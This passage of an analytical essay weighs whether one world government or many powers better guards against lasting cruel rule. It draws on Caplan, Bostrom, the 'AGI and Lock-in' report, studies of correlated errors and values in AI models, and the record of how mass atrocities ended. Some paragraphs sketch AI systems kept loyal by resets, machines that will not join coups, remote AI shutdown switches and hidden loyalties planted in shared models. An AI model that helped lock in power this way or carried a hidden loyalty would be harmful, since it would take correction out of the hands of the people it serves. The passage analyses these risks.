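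He thinks the main reason was that they could see freer countries, where people were obviously richer and happier. Senior officials were especially likely to see this for themselves, so they lost faith in their own system. A regime can avoid this exposure by cutting itself off, as Albania and North Korea did, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas and may eventually fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk.

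A totalitarian world government would not face this choice. Its officials would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible, and its economy and science could stagnate without any rival overtaking it. Stagnation might even help the regime because, as Caplan points out, avoiding all change is easier than avoiding only the changes that threaten it.

The evidence for this account is thin. Caplan himself says that the collapse of the Soviet bloc is basically one data point. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than 75 years beside a much richer South, so unfavourable comparisons can take a very long time to bring a regime down, if they ever do. Khrushchev denounced Stalin only three years after Stalin's death, and fear of another Stalin may explain that at least as well as envy of the West. A world state's officials would also have reason to fear a ruler who might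 have them shot.

Several totalitarian powers could also help each other survive. In Orwell's *1984*, three of them share the world and fight a permanent war, and an official in any of them who looked abroad would see the same misery as at home. So in Caplan's account, having at least one free country in the world protects people, and having many countries makes that more likely.

### Technologies that could solve the succession problem

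Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last longer. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, without mass video surveillance. The main threat to such a regime comes from people inside the party who hide their doubts and rise to the top.

In future, brain scans might expose hidden sceptics, and genetic tests might exclude people predisposed to critical thinking. A more ambitious regime could take over reproduction and breed loyal citizens. Psychiatric drugs might make people docile without making them much less productive.

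If rulers lived longer, successions would be rarer. Caplan thinks that Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition. But *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a report on how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make institutions last, mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because Stalin and Mao had an unusually firm hold on power for dictators.

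Some of these technologies could also make a regime less cruel. According to Caplan, totalitarian states needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power. The main function of the brutality was to turn ordinary people into willing servants. If drugs or genetic engineering could do that, a regime would need much less terror, as in Huxley's *Brave New World*. But this only helps when the ruler uses terror as a means of control. A ruler who believes that his enemies deserve to suffer would go on hurting them, and the same technologies would keep him in power.

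### How likely is it?

Caplan estimates the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He presents his figures as guesses meant to make disagreements clearer.

| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents are free to decide how to use it | 3% |
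| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall for a thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These figures don't fit together well. If a single world government brings a 25% risk and the overall risk is 5%, the chance of a single world government is at most 20%. Yet elsewhere in the chapter Caplan writes that one "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than a 50% chance, the overall risk should be at least 12.5%.

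The 0.1% figure also makes a divided world look safer than it may be, because it assumes that the number of countries never falls, which rules out conquest by a tyrant. Bostrom warned that one power might conquer the rest after a technological breakthrough. Caplan replied that modern communications make it very unlikely that one country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough.

Bostrom also objected that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. Caplan answered that any world government will probably begin democratically, and that the danger is that it might turn totalitarian later, when no free country is left as a safety valve. This answer is much weaker if he is wrong about technological breakthroughs, because refusing a democratic world government would still leave totalitarians a way to take over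 the world by conquest.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a more recent article from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, gives a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible within about a century, a 25% chance that someone then tries to use it for this, and a 5% chance that they succeed. Multiplied together, these give about 0.3%. If the risk stayed the same for ten centuries, it would add up to about 3%, which is not far from Caplan's 5%. Both totals are still guesses, and 80,000 Hours is very unsure of all three of its numbers.

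### Goals that outlive their owners

The regime that Caplan imagines still depends on people, who can change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove this dependence. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim that a nearly permanent institution would be feasible, but make no claim about how likely it is.

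Such an institution would need an exact record of what its founders wanted. Written laws are a poor record, because nobody can ask their dead authors about a case they didn't foresee. Digital minds would be a better one. The founders could explain their wishes at length to an AI system, or perhaps store emulations of their own brains, and the institution could consult these minds whenever a new question came up. Keeping several copies and going by the majority would also stop copying errors from building up. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being wrong about some item, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000.

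The AI systems that did the work would also have to stay loyal, but learning new things might gradually change their goals. The institution could keep resetting them to an earlier version that it had tested. For an important decision, it could start many fresh copies, give each the evidence in a different order and compare their answers. If they disagreed, it could avoid the question. In the extreme case, it could stop all progress in philosophy and technology, which is a version of Caplan's rule of avoiding all change.

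Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. If it kept copies of everything important all over the Earth, no local disaster could destroy it. It would need only enough surveillance to stop other people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or settling space independently. Coups usually depend on soldiers or security forces taking part or standing aside, which loyal machines would not do.

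Finnveden and colleagues think that such an institution could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They find the arguments about storage and defence solid but are less certain of the argument about loyalty, because nobody yet knows how to make AGI reliably share its owners' goals, and they can't rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident about a stagnant civilisation on Earth. The institution's founders could begin by securing a few decades of stability, then extend it as the technology improved, so there might be no single moment when everyone saw what was happening.

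In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation is locked into a terrible form. According to the EA Forum's entry on dystopias, Ord distinguishes three types by how many of the inhabitants want to live that way. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one.

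Caplan's world state would be an enforced dystopia. Rivals in a destructive race that none can leave could end up in an undesired dystopia, which counts against a divided world. A desired dystopia would not require anyone to capture the government. If most voters in a world democracy wanted eternal torment for the wicked, as a minority did in the survey on punishment, their parliament could order it.

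Ord's category covers any civilisation "with little or no value", which might include a contented, drugged population as well as a tortured one, so suffering has to be judged separately. 80,000 Hours' *S-risks* describes a perpetual totalitarian dictatorship as one outcome that could be worse than extinction. Researchers on s-risks often worry about even worse outcomes, such as the same dictatorship spreading into space.

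### One ruler or a long line of rulers

Permanence matters to the variance argument because it determines how many rulers the world gets over time. Suppose a world government gets a new leader every generation, and each has a 1% chance of being cruel, whatever the last one was like. Over a hundred generations, the humane and the cruel leaders average out, much as ten rulers of different territories do. If the first leader's values last forever, the expected amount of suffering is still 1% of the maximum, but the whole outcome depends on whether that one leader is cruel.

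It would be worse if only cruel rulers made themselves permanent, and there is reason to expect this. Humane rulers are more likely to hold another election, while *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics resist further reflection and try to lock in their values.

In each generation, let c be the chance that cruel people take over a humane world government, and r the chance that a humane government replaces a cruel one. The long-run share of time under cruel rule is c/(c + r). This is Sah and Stiglitz's formula for bad managers, with generations in place of appointments. The table shows the result when c is 1%.

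| Chance per generation that cruel rule ends (r) | Long-run share of time under cruel rule |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

In this case permanence raises the expected amount of suffering as well as the spread, so even someone with no special fear of the worst outcomes would have a reason to avoid a world government that nobody could win back. If r were zero, so that a captured government never recovered, a 1% risk of capture in each generation would add up to a 63% chance of capture within a hundred generations.

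The same formula applies to each country in a divided world. Dividing power therefore helps only if it makes capture less likely or recovery more likely. Caplan's history suggests that recovery used to be fairly quick, since Stalin and Mao both had much milder successors. AI could make recovery harder in single countries too. 80,000 Hours suggests that totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future through a regime that entrenches itself in one powerful country. If neighbours could no longer do anything about such regimes, the countries of a divided world might be captured one after another, and the long-run share of people under cruel rule would be the same as in a world state.

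Humane values could become permanent too. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to have an institution that protects basic rights and that people can change only through a few accepted processes, such as voting or moral reflection. Some such stability may even be necessary to prevent a worse lock-in. If a humane world government could reduce c to zero, cruel rule would eventually end for good, as long as r was above zero. If r were also zero, whichever kind of government came first would last forever.

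### Which offices would a captor need?

The main argument for accepting some risk of capture is that other dangers may require a world authority. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom considered a future invention that would make it easy for small groups to destroy civilisation, as if anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen. He argued that preventing a catastrophe might then require extremely effective policing and global governance. 80,000 Hours thinks this should not be read as a call for a global surveillance state, because the argument is about what would be necessary if such inventions existed.

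Caplan accepts that a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action. He worries that exaggerated fears of doom will persuade people to unite the world when they don't need to. A person who cares only about deliberate suffering might reject even his concession, because nobody could be tortured after extinction. But some inventions could help a tyrant. A weapon that guaranteed victory to whoever used it first could let one state conquer the others, unless a world authority kept it out of everyone's hands.

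How easily a captor could turn a world authority into a totalitarian state depends on what the authority controls. Caplan quotes a standard list of totalitarian features from the historian Richard Pipes: an all-embracing ideology, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of the media and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. A captor can bring his own ideology and party, but he has to gain control of the police, the army, the media and the economy.

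| Design | What a captor would have to take | Who could still resist |
|---|---|---|
| World state with its own army and police | The top offices of one government | Its own soldiers and officials, if they are human |
| Federation whose members keep their own forces | The central government and most member governments | The remaining members, with weapons |
| Narrow authority that can switch off dangerous technology everywhere | The office that controls the switch | States that can manage without the technology or disconnect it |
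| League that only keeps the peace among its members | Hardly anything of use to him | All the members |

A world state is the easiest for totalitarians to use, because its government already has everything on Pipes's list except the ideology and the party. Resistance would have to come from inside it. 80,000 Hours notes that military leaders have sometimes refused orders they thought were tyrannical, and that autonomous weapons would weaken this protection.

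In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that people have two things to fear, anarchy among armed states and a hierarchy that dominates everyone, and that the remedy for both is a system in which the parts restrain each other. His historical model is the United States between its founding and the Civil War, when the states kept their own militias and the central government had only a small army. Anyone who seized the central government would have commanded few soldiers, and the states could have fought back. The weakness of the design is that states that can fight the central government can also fight each other, as the Civil War showed. The states' power also protected slavery.

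A world authority with narrow powers may be less safe than it looks. 80,000 Hours suggests that shared institutions might one day monitor the development of advanced AI and use remote shutdown technology to stop dictators and other malicious actors from using it. Such a body would have no army, media or control over the economy. But if armies and economies came to run on AI, whoever controlled the shutdown could disable every rival's systems and leave their own running. Narrow powers also tend to grow. Caplan argues that a world environmental agency strong enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because environmental policy affects much of the economy.

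The usual protection is to divide control of such powers. Kant thought that even a "race of devils" could organise a state if they were intelligent, because a good constitution sets selfish people against each other so that their bad intentions cancel out. He was writing about government within one state, but the idea also works for an authority above states. Suppose ten governments each hold a key to the shutdown system and it takes six keys to use it. If each government has a 5% chance of being taken over by totalitarians, independently of the others, the chance that totalitarians get at least six keys is about one in 360,000.

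The rule's drawback is that five governments could also block action against a member that was torturing its own people. AI could help protect the rule. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rival powers might jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise between them, and these could be built to resist any later leader who wanted to abolish it. Anyone trying to capture the government would then have to corrupt the design at the start, or find a flaw in it that nobody could later correct.

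Ten keys protect against capture only to the extent that the people who hold them differ. If there is a 1% chance that one movement takes power in all ten governments, or that one company has built a hidden loyalty into the AI systems they all rely on, the risk of capture is at least 1%, however many keys there are.

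## What if the many actors share the same values?

Ten rulers average each other out only if their values differ. Real rulers copy successful neighbours, give way to stronger ones, react to the same enemies and compete under the same conditions. The simple model ignored these influences by drawing each ruler's character independently.

### Ten actors that count as two

In the last section, r stood for the chance of recovering from cruel rule. Here it stands for the correlation between any two rulers' cruelty. It is 0 if one ruler's character gives no clue to another's, and 1 if the two are always both cruel or both humane. If suffering is proportional to power, n equal rulers produce a variance of

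**p(1 − p) · (r + (1 − r)/n)**

where p is still the chance that any given ruler is cruel. At r = 0 this is the earlier result for independent rulers, and at r = 1 it is the sole ruler's variance, p(1 − p). Adding rulers shrinks only the second term in the bracket, so the variance never falls below r times the sole ruler's variance.

The effective number of actors is how many fully independent rulers would give the same averaging:

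**n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

Ten rulers with a correlation of r = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent rulers. A hundred such rulers count as 1.98, and no number of them can count as more than 1/r, which is 2. Even with a correlation of 0.1, ten rulers count as only about five.

Two worlds with the same correlation between rulers can still differ in their worst outcomes. Suppose that ten rulers all copy one person's character in half of all futures and are independent in the other half. The correlation between any two of them is then 0.5. If each ruler has a 1% chance of being cruel, the chance that all ten are cruel is about 0.5%, half the chance that a sole ruler is cruel. If the ten were always independent, it would be one in a hundred billion billion.

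Suppose instead that each ruler separately has a 71% chance of copying the same person. The correlation is again 0.5, but it is rare for all ten to copy him.

| Arrangement | Variance, compared with one ruler | Chance that every ruler is cruel | Average suffering in the worst 1% of futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Ten rulers, all copying one person in half of futures | 55% | 0.5% | 57% |
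| Ten rulers, each with a 71% chance of copying one person | 55% | 0.03% | 71% |
| Ten independent rulers | 10% | practically zero | 14% |

If ten rulers separately copy the same person's values, at least one of them will almost always be humane. But the worst 1% of futures become worse, because whenever that person is cruel, about seven of the ten rulers are cruel too.

The expected suffering is 1% of the maximum in every row, because correlation alone doesn't change an average. But correlation does change how many rulers are left to object. Suppose neighbours prevent 30% of the suffering whenever any of them is humane. With ten independent rulers, the expected suffering falls to 0.7%. If all ten copy one person in half of futures, it falls only to 0.85%, because half of the suffering occurs in futures where nobody wants to prevent it.

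### Waves of government

Forms of government tend to spread and retreat in waves. In *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues that sudden shifts of power among the leading states produced the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism. His statistical tests support the link even after he controls for domestic conditions and the influence of neighbouring countries.

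Gunitsky describes three ways a rising power spreads its system. It can use force, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe in the late 1940s, or offer money and trade, as the United States did with the Marshall Plan. Other countries may also copy the system because the power's success suggests that it works. Europeans took up democracy after the First World War largely by imitation, since the United States did little to promote it. The Depression then discredited the American model, while Germany's quick recovery in the 1930s made fascism look effective.

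Reviewers of Gunitsky's 2017 book *Aftershocks* doubted some of these cases. In a discussion by Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues (2019, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*), Kyle Lascurettes points out that Germany never overtook the United States in the 1930s. He also notes that the Soviet Union still scored above the United States on a standard index of national power in the mid-1980s, and lost most of its strength between 1990 and 1992. Communist governments in Eastern Europe were already falling by then, so the change of governments may have caused the loss of power. Gunitsky replied that Soviet reforms may well have started the process, but that the effect on other countries was much the same as in earlier cases.

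Which came first matters little for the variance argument, because many countries changed together either way. They might also change together because events in one country can embolden people elsewhere without any pressure from a great power, according to *International Influences and Democratic Regression in Interwar Europe*. Great powers also don't always spread their own system. During the Cold War, the United States backed coups against elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile.

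For the same long-run average, a wave of cruelty weakens the averaging more when it is concentrated in fewer decades. If p, the chance that a ruler is cruel, is zero in nine decades out of ten and 10% in the tenth, with rulers independent within each decade, the long-run average is 1%. The correlation between rulers is then about 0.09, and ten rulers average out as well as 5.5 independent ones would. If p is instead 50% in one decade out of fifty and zero in the rest, the average is still 1%, but the correlation is about 0.5 and ten rulers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones.

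The twentieth century had moments that resemble the second case. In the early 1940s, Hitler and Stalin held most of Europe between them, Japan was waging a brutal war of conquest in Asia, and Mao's followers were gaining ground in China. But cruelty was probably less correlated across countries than forms of government were, because imitators often copied only part of a system. Fascist movements appeared all over interwar Europe, but most of the dictatorships that took power there were more conventional, and few killed on anything like the Nazi scale.

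Waves also recede, though not all in the same way, so a world that is cruel in one decade may be humane in the next. In a working paper on why democratic waves collapse, Gunitsky argues that they always end in partial or total reversal because enthusiasm fades, the coalitions that overthrew the old regime split, autocrats learn how to resist, and the great power that promoted democracy loses interest. In his reply to the reviewers, he says that these explanations don't apply to the fascist and communist waves. Foreign armies ended the fascist wave, and the Soviet Union held the communist one in place by force.

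If Gunitsky is right, waves of humane government tend to fade by themselves, while waves of cruel government may last until someone defeats them or their sponsors give up. Democracy's recent decline fits the first pattern. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, indices of democracy rose through the 1990s and have fallen since about 2004. There are only two cases of cruel waves, and both ended, but the technologies for permanent rule discussed earlier could keep a future one from ending. If they became available at the height of a wave of dictatorship, dozens of governments might make themselves permanent within the same few years.

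### Opposed creeds, similar methods

The correlation in the formula measures whether the actors tend to be similarly cruel, and two rulers can be equally cruel while disagreeing about everything else. Nazis and communists saw each other as mortal enemies, but both ran concentration camps.

Hostility can make opponents more alike. People who believe the other side will destroy them become more willing to break rules and use violence, which gives the other side more reason for the same fear. In interwar Europe, fear of a communist revolution led many conservatives to accept dictatorship. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a risk of mutual radicalisation in the United States today, where the main political coalitions increasingly treat their contest as a struggle for survival.

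Unlike simple copying, provocation raises the average amount of cruelty. Suppose two powers share the world, each has a 1% chance of turning cruel on its own, and whenever exactly one does, there is a 50% chance that the other follows. Each power's total chance of being cruel is then about 1.5%, and the correlation between them is about 0.66. The expected suffering is about 50% higher than it would be without provocation.

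Restraint may spread in a similar way if one side's moderation makes the other feel safer. The American example concerns parties within one country, so the problem would remain under a world government, which would remove foreign enemies but not domestic ones.

### What competition selects for

Rulers could also become alike without influencing each other, if competition eliminates every kind but one. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways unrestrained competition might remove everything people value while still producing complex and intelligent organisations. In one, people gradually hand over their thinking to more efficient programs that are not conscious, until nobody is left to experience anything. In the other, minds that do repetitive work without rest or pleasure are the most productive and replace all others.

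*The Future of Human Evolution* claims that if competition tends towards such outcomes, humanity can avoid them only by forming a singleton, which could change the conditions that decide who succeeds. Bostrom says there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that competition has this tendency. But the argument reverses the usual case for many powers. If competition leaves only one set of values, dividing the world only delays uniformity, and nobody chooses which values remain.

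Kaj Sotala makes a related point about AI in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), using the example of "Spiegelman's monsters", strands of RNA in a laboratory experiment that only had to get copied. Over many rounds, they lost most of their length, because short strands copied faster. Sotala suggests that AI systems without the burden of respecting human life and property might similarly outcompete those that protect people.

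The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, whether this problem would remain even if AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted. He contrasts good values with "locust-like" ones, which seek growth and power for their own sake. A society that cares about beauty or preventing suffering uses resources on them that a locust-like society would put into further growth.

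Good actors could grow as fast as the locusts and pursue their other aims later, though they might change along the way. They might not need to keep up if defence takes far fewer resources than conquest, because a small humane power could then survive next to a much larger one. One commenter on the talk guessed that doing nothing about locusts would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%, but agreed that people would need serious precautions if attackers had the advantage in space.

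None of these winners is cruel in the sense used here. A locust gains nothing from torturing people, and a state that persecutes them has to pay guards and loses workers. Competition for efficiency could therefore eliminate sadists and zealots as well as altruists. If it cut the chance of a cruel ruler from 1% to 0.1% and made all ten rulers identical, the variance in deliberate suffering would be almost the same as for ten independent rulers with a 1% chance each. The expected amount would be a tenth as high.

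This depends on cruelty being a handicap, but cruelty sometimes brings advantages. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics can use methods other people reject, as Iran did when it used child soldiers in human-wave attacks. Full democracies also spend about 40% less on their armed forces than authoritarian regimes. But these advantages have not been decisive so far. Liberal democracies control roughly three-quarters of the world's economic output, and the essay finds that lethal experiments on prisoners never gave fanatical regimes a large advantage.

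The stronger objection to relying on efficiency is that it would do little about incidental suffering and might increase it. The essay suggests that a future regime, like the indifferent machine discussed earlier, could exploit digital minds for economic gain even if they suffered extremely. Bostrom's world of endless drudgery could be similar if its workers were conscious. Someone who worries about all suffering therefore has much less reason to welcome competition between efficient powers than someone who worries only about cruelty.

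### Dependence on the same AI models

If governments use AI systems for advice, policing and defence, rulers with different characters may make similar decisions. Having several suppliers helps only if their systems differ, and researchers have recently measured how much they differ.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%,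 although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

AI researchers have begun to apply the formula for the effective number of actors to panels of AI models. The statistician Leslie Kish used the formula in survey research to show how much less information a sample gives when the people in it resemble each other. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to make judgments such as whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could not have raised the count above about 2.6. Human annotators did better, counting as between 4 and 5.8 independent judges.

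More capable models do worse by this measure. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they judged which of two answers was better. Though they came from rival companies, the three models together counted as 1.4 judges. Adding five weaker models, whose files anyone can download, to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. So a group of governments that wanted independent checks might do better to include some less capable models, though it would lose accuracy on many decisions.

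Other tasks give similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that thirty numerical estimates from different small models counted as 1.65 independent estimates. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models sorting software packages counted as 1.6 independent models.

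Kim and colleagues also simulated how such similarity affects the people models judge. Each of up to 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so shared errors don't explain the whole gap. But if ten countries used similar models to decide who was a security threat, a person wrongly accused by one country might well be accused by the others too.

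Models that make the same mistakes don't necessarily share cruel values, however, and studies disagree about how similar models' values are. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave five American and five Chinese models 3,000 everyday dilemmas, each with a choice of actions that expressed different values. All ten models chose each value at almost the same rate, with correlations of 0.99 to 1 between models. Among 47 American participants, the correlation between two people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this difference comes from the method, because each person answered only about 110 questions, which made their results noisier than those of models that answered thousands.

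Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who had answered an international survey of values, and also found that the models were very similar, clustering closely at the edge of the human range. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a different questionnaire, based on a theory that sorts moral concerns into types such as care, loyalty and authority. But he found that models differed from each other as well as from people, and that the differences grew as models became more capable. All three studies rely on survey questions or ordinary dilemmas, which are a poor test of whether a model would help run a prison camp.

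### When the shared values are good

Correlation also makes a world without any cruelty more likely. If ten rulers all copy one person in half of futures, the chance that none of them is cruel rises from 90.4% to 94.7%. Someone who mainly wants no cruelty anywhere would therefore prefer the similar rulers, for the same reason she might prefer a single ruler.

Humane values have spread widely. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that classical liberalism grew in 250 years from the ideas of a few philosophers into something most governments at least claim to want. It predicts that open societies will keep attracting people because they offer most of them a better life. If that attraction is strong, powers may become similar mostly because people choose the same good arrangements, and p will fall as r rises. But a government that only claims to share these values doesn't count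 as sharing them, and many states with liberal constitutions torture prisoners.

The values that researchers have measured in AI models are also fairly reassuring. In the questionnaire that Huang and colleagues used, the models' answers gave priority to independence, concern for all people and kindness to those close to them, and little weight to power. If every government's police and army ran on models like these, and no government could alter them, a ruler who wanted to start a persecution in any of the ten countries would face unwilling staff.

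However, the models' questionnaire answers correlated only weakly with their choices in the dilemmas, at about 0.3. Rulers could also alter the models. While trying to bring models closer to human preferences, Zhang and colleagues shifted some values just by changing the instructions, and shifted those that were harder to change with limited retraining. A government with its own copy could try to make it cruel, though the researchers did not attempt this. The humane models in nine other countries would then protect that government's victims only if those countries were willing to act.

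## Do other powers stop a cruel one?

Neighbours have seldom used force to save a cruel government's victims, and in the best-known exceptions, that government had attacked them first. This counts against the argument for many powers, which assumes that the humane ones restrain the worst. In the model, *a* is the share of deliberate suffering that other powers prevent or that victims escape.

Outside help matters more because people under the worst regimes have rarely freed themselves. Non-violent movements have brought down many governments, but *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that protest did not overthrow the most totalitarian ones. Foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge.

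### How mass killings end

In *How very massive atrocities end*, Conley and Hazlett (2021) examined all 43 atrocities since 1945 in which a government or armed group killed at least 50,000 civilians, and sorted them by how the killing stopped.

| How the killing ended | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The perpetrators achieved their aims | 16 | 37% |
| The perpetrators kept their power but changed strategy | 16 | 37% |
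| Domestic or foreign forces defeated the perpetrators | 11 | 26% |

Foreign armed intervention was the main reason the killing ended in only four cases, and a neutral peacekeeping mission was the main reason in none. According to the World Peace Foundation's *New Dataset and Typology*, a summary of the study, campaigns in which the killers got what they wanted lasted 3.9 years on average, compared with 7.3 years for the rest.

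Outsiders did more than these four cases suggest. Conley and Hazlett find that foreign governments often encouraged perpetrators to change strategy, and that killings have more often ended this way in recent decades. The methods include raising the financial or political cost of the killing, backing moderates inside the regime, and mediating.

The dataset probably understates how often neighbours stop or prevent atrocities, because it contains only those that reached 50,000 deaths. It would omit a massacre that a foreign army stopped at 10,000 deaths, or one that a ruler never started because he feared his neighbours. The researchers thought other analysts might classify nine of the endings differently.

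The World Peace Foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End*, a briefing on case studies from six parts of the world, concludes that local and regional politics decide when the killing stops. Perpetrators mostly want to gain or secure power, and they stop when violence no longer helps. Outside pressure can work on them, but it should work less well on a ruler who wants suffering for its own sake, because he has no further aim that he could pursue by other means. So *a* is probably lowest for the fanatics who account for most of the expected suffering in the model.

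### Three neighbours that acted

In March 1971 Pakistan's army attacked political leaders, students and Hindus in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, where a party that wanted autonomy had won an election. The death toll is very uncertain. Tufts University's *Bangladesh*, one of the case studies behind the dataset, puts it at up to 500,000, while other sources say up to three million. Between seven and ten million people fled to India, which trained and aided Bengali fighters. After Pakistan bombed Indian airfields, India invaded openly on 3 December, and the Pakistani army in the east surrendered thirteen days later.

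Origins' *The Bangladesh Liberation War* reports that India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, gave "purely humanitarian reasons" for intervening. But India was also sheltering millions of refugees and had a chance to split Pakistan, its main rival, in two.

The Khmer Rouge took power in Cambodia in 1975 and killed or starved about a fifth of the population. From 1977 they also attacked Vietnam, a much stronger country. Vietnam said little about compassion when it invaded on Christmas Day 1978. It took the capital in January, which ended the mass killing, according to Tufts University's *Introducing the case studies*.

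Idi Amin's soldiers killed at least 100,000 people in Uganda, by most estimates. In 1978 he invaded a border region of Tanzania. The Tanzanian army set out to recover the territory, then continued to the Ugandan capital with a force of exiles and overthrew him in April 1979. *The Ugandan–Tanzanian War*, a chapter on the legality of Tanzania's invasion, finds that the facts only partly support the later view that it was an early humanitarian intervention.

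All three neighbours won within months of committing their armies, so the regimes were not especially hard to beat. But Vietnam waited more than three years and Tanzania waited eight. Amin's crimes were publicly known before Tanzania acted. In 1977 the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights body, reported that many sources put the dead at well over 100,000.

The victims' rescue therefore depended on their rulers' recklessness. If the Khmer Rouge had left Vietnam alone, nothing in this record suggests that anyone would have removed them. A cautious torturer who never attacked another country would have been safer than Amin. Fanatics are easier to stop because they are prone to reckless attacks like Japan's on Pearl Harbor.

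Intervention did not save everyone, and the approach of defeat could speed up the killing. Two days before the Pakistani army surrendered in East Pakistan, an allied militia rounded up writers, professors and doctors in Dhaka and murdered them. The historian Ben Kiernan writes that the worst slaughter in Cambodia took place in the regime's last six months, in areas bordering Vietnam.

New perpetrators sometimes emerged after an intervention. Bengalis killed an estimated 50,000 Biharis, a Muslim minority that many Bengalis associated with Pakistan, and some of this violence came after the war. In Uganda, mass killing resumed under Milton Obote, who took power a few leaders after Amin, and Tufts University dates its end to the victory of domestic rebels in 1986. The share a should therefore count only what an intervention prevents on balance.

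### Governments that stood aside, or helped the killers

In the same three cases, other powers also declined to help, or helped the wrong side. The American consul general in Dhaka, Archer Blood, denounced the killing in a famous telegram, but, as Holocaust Museum Houston's *Bangladesh, 1971* recounts, the Nixon administration refused to intervene. Pakistan was an American ally in the Cold War.

Libya sent about 2,000 soldiers to defend Amin and threatened to attack Tanzania. China, the United States and most Western countries backed the Khmer Rouge after Vietnam drove it out, as it opposed Vietnam and its Soviet ally. The Khmer Rouge kept Cambodia's seat at the United Nations for more than a decade. Governments largely overlooked the illegality of Tanzania's invasion but not of Vietnam's, although Vietnam had ended the larger slaughter.

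In other cases, no other country invaded. In Guatemala, the army carried out mass killings of the indigenous Maya between 1981 and 1983, moved survivors into guarded settlements, and stopped once it had achieved its political aims. In Burundi, an army dominated by the Tutsi minority repeatedly responded to Hutu attacks with massacres in the 1970s and 1980s. Both states kept their international standing, and the World Peace Foundation concludes that governments could generally use overwhelming force against civilians during the Cold War without losing theirs.

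Neither conflict threatened a stronger neighbour's security the way Amin threatened Tanzania's. Rival blocs also had reason to overlook the crimes of useful partners. A world of many powers has more potential rescuers than a world of two, but also more potential patrons for a cruel regime.

Outside action since the Cold War has had mixed results:

- In East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied, an activist network attracted international attention, and a reforming Indonesian president let Australian troops in. Timor became independent. In Papua, which attracted far less attention, Indonesia kept control.
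- In Darfur, in western Sudan, a small group of African ceasefire monitors helped to reduce the violence. The arrival of a much larger UN force did not coincide with a further fall.
- In Iraq, after the American-led invasion of 2003, civilians suffered more than a decade of fluctuating violence in spite of foreign troops, trials and aid.

The American invasion of Iraq had mainly political and military aims, though some of its supporters cited human rights. It shows that even successfully removing a cruel ruler can cause a great deal of incidental suffering, which the model leaves out.

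### Sovereignty as a shield

The norm that each government manages its own affairs gives states a further reason not to interfere. According to an article from the University of Richmond, one defender of American policy in 1971 presented it as respect for Pakistan's autonomy. A critic, Donald Smith, replied that the United States had condemned war when others waged it but had been "much more tolerant of genocide".

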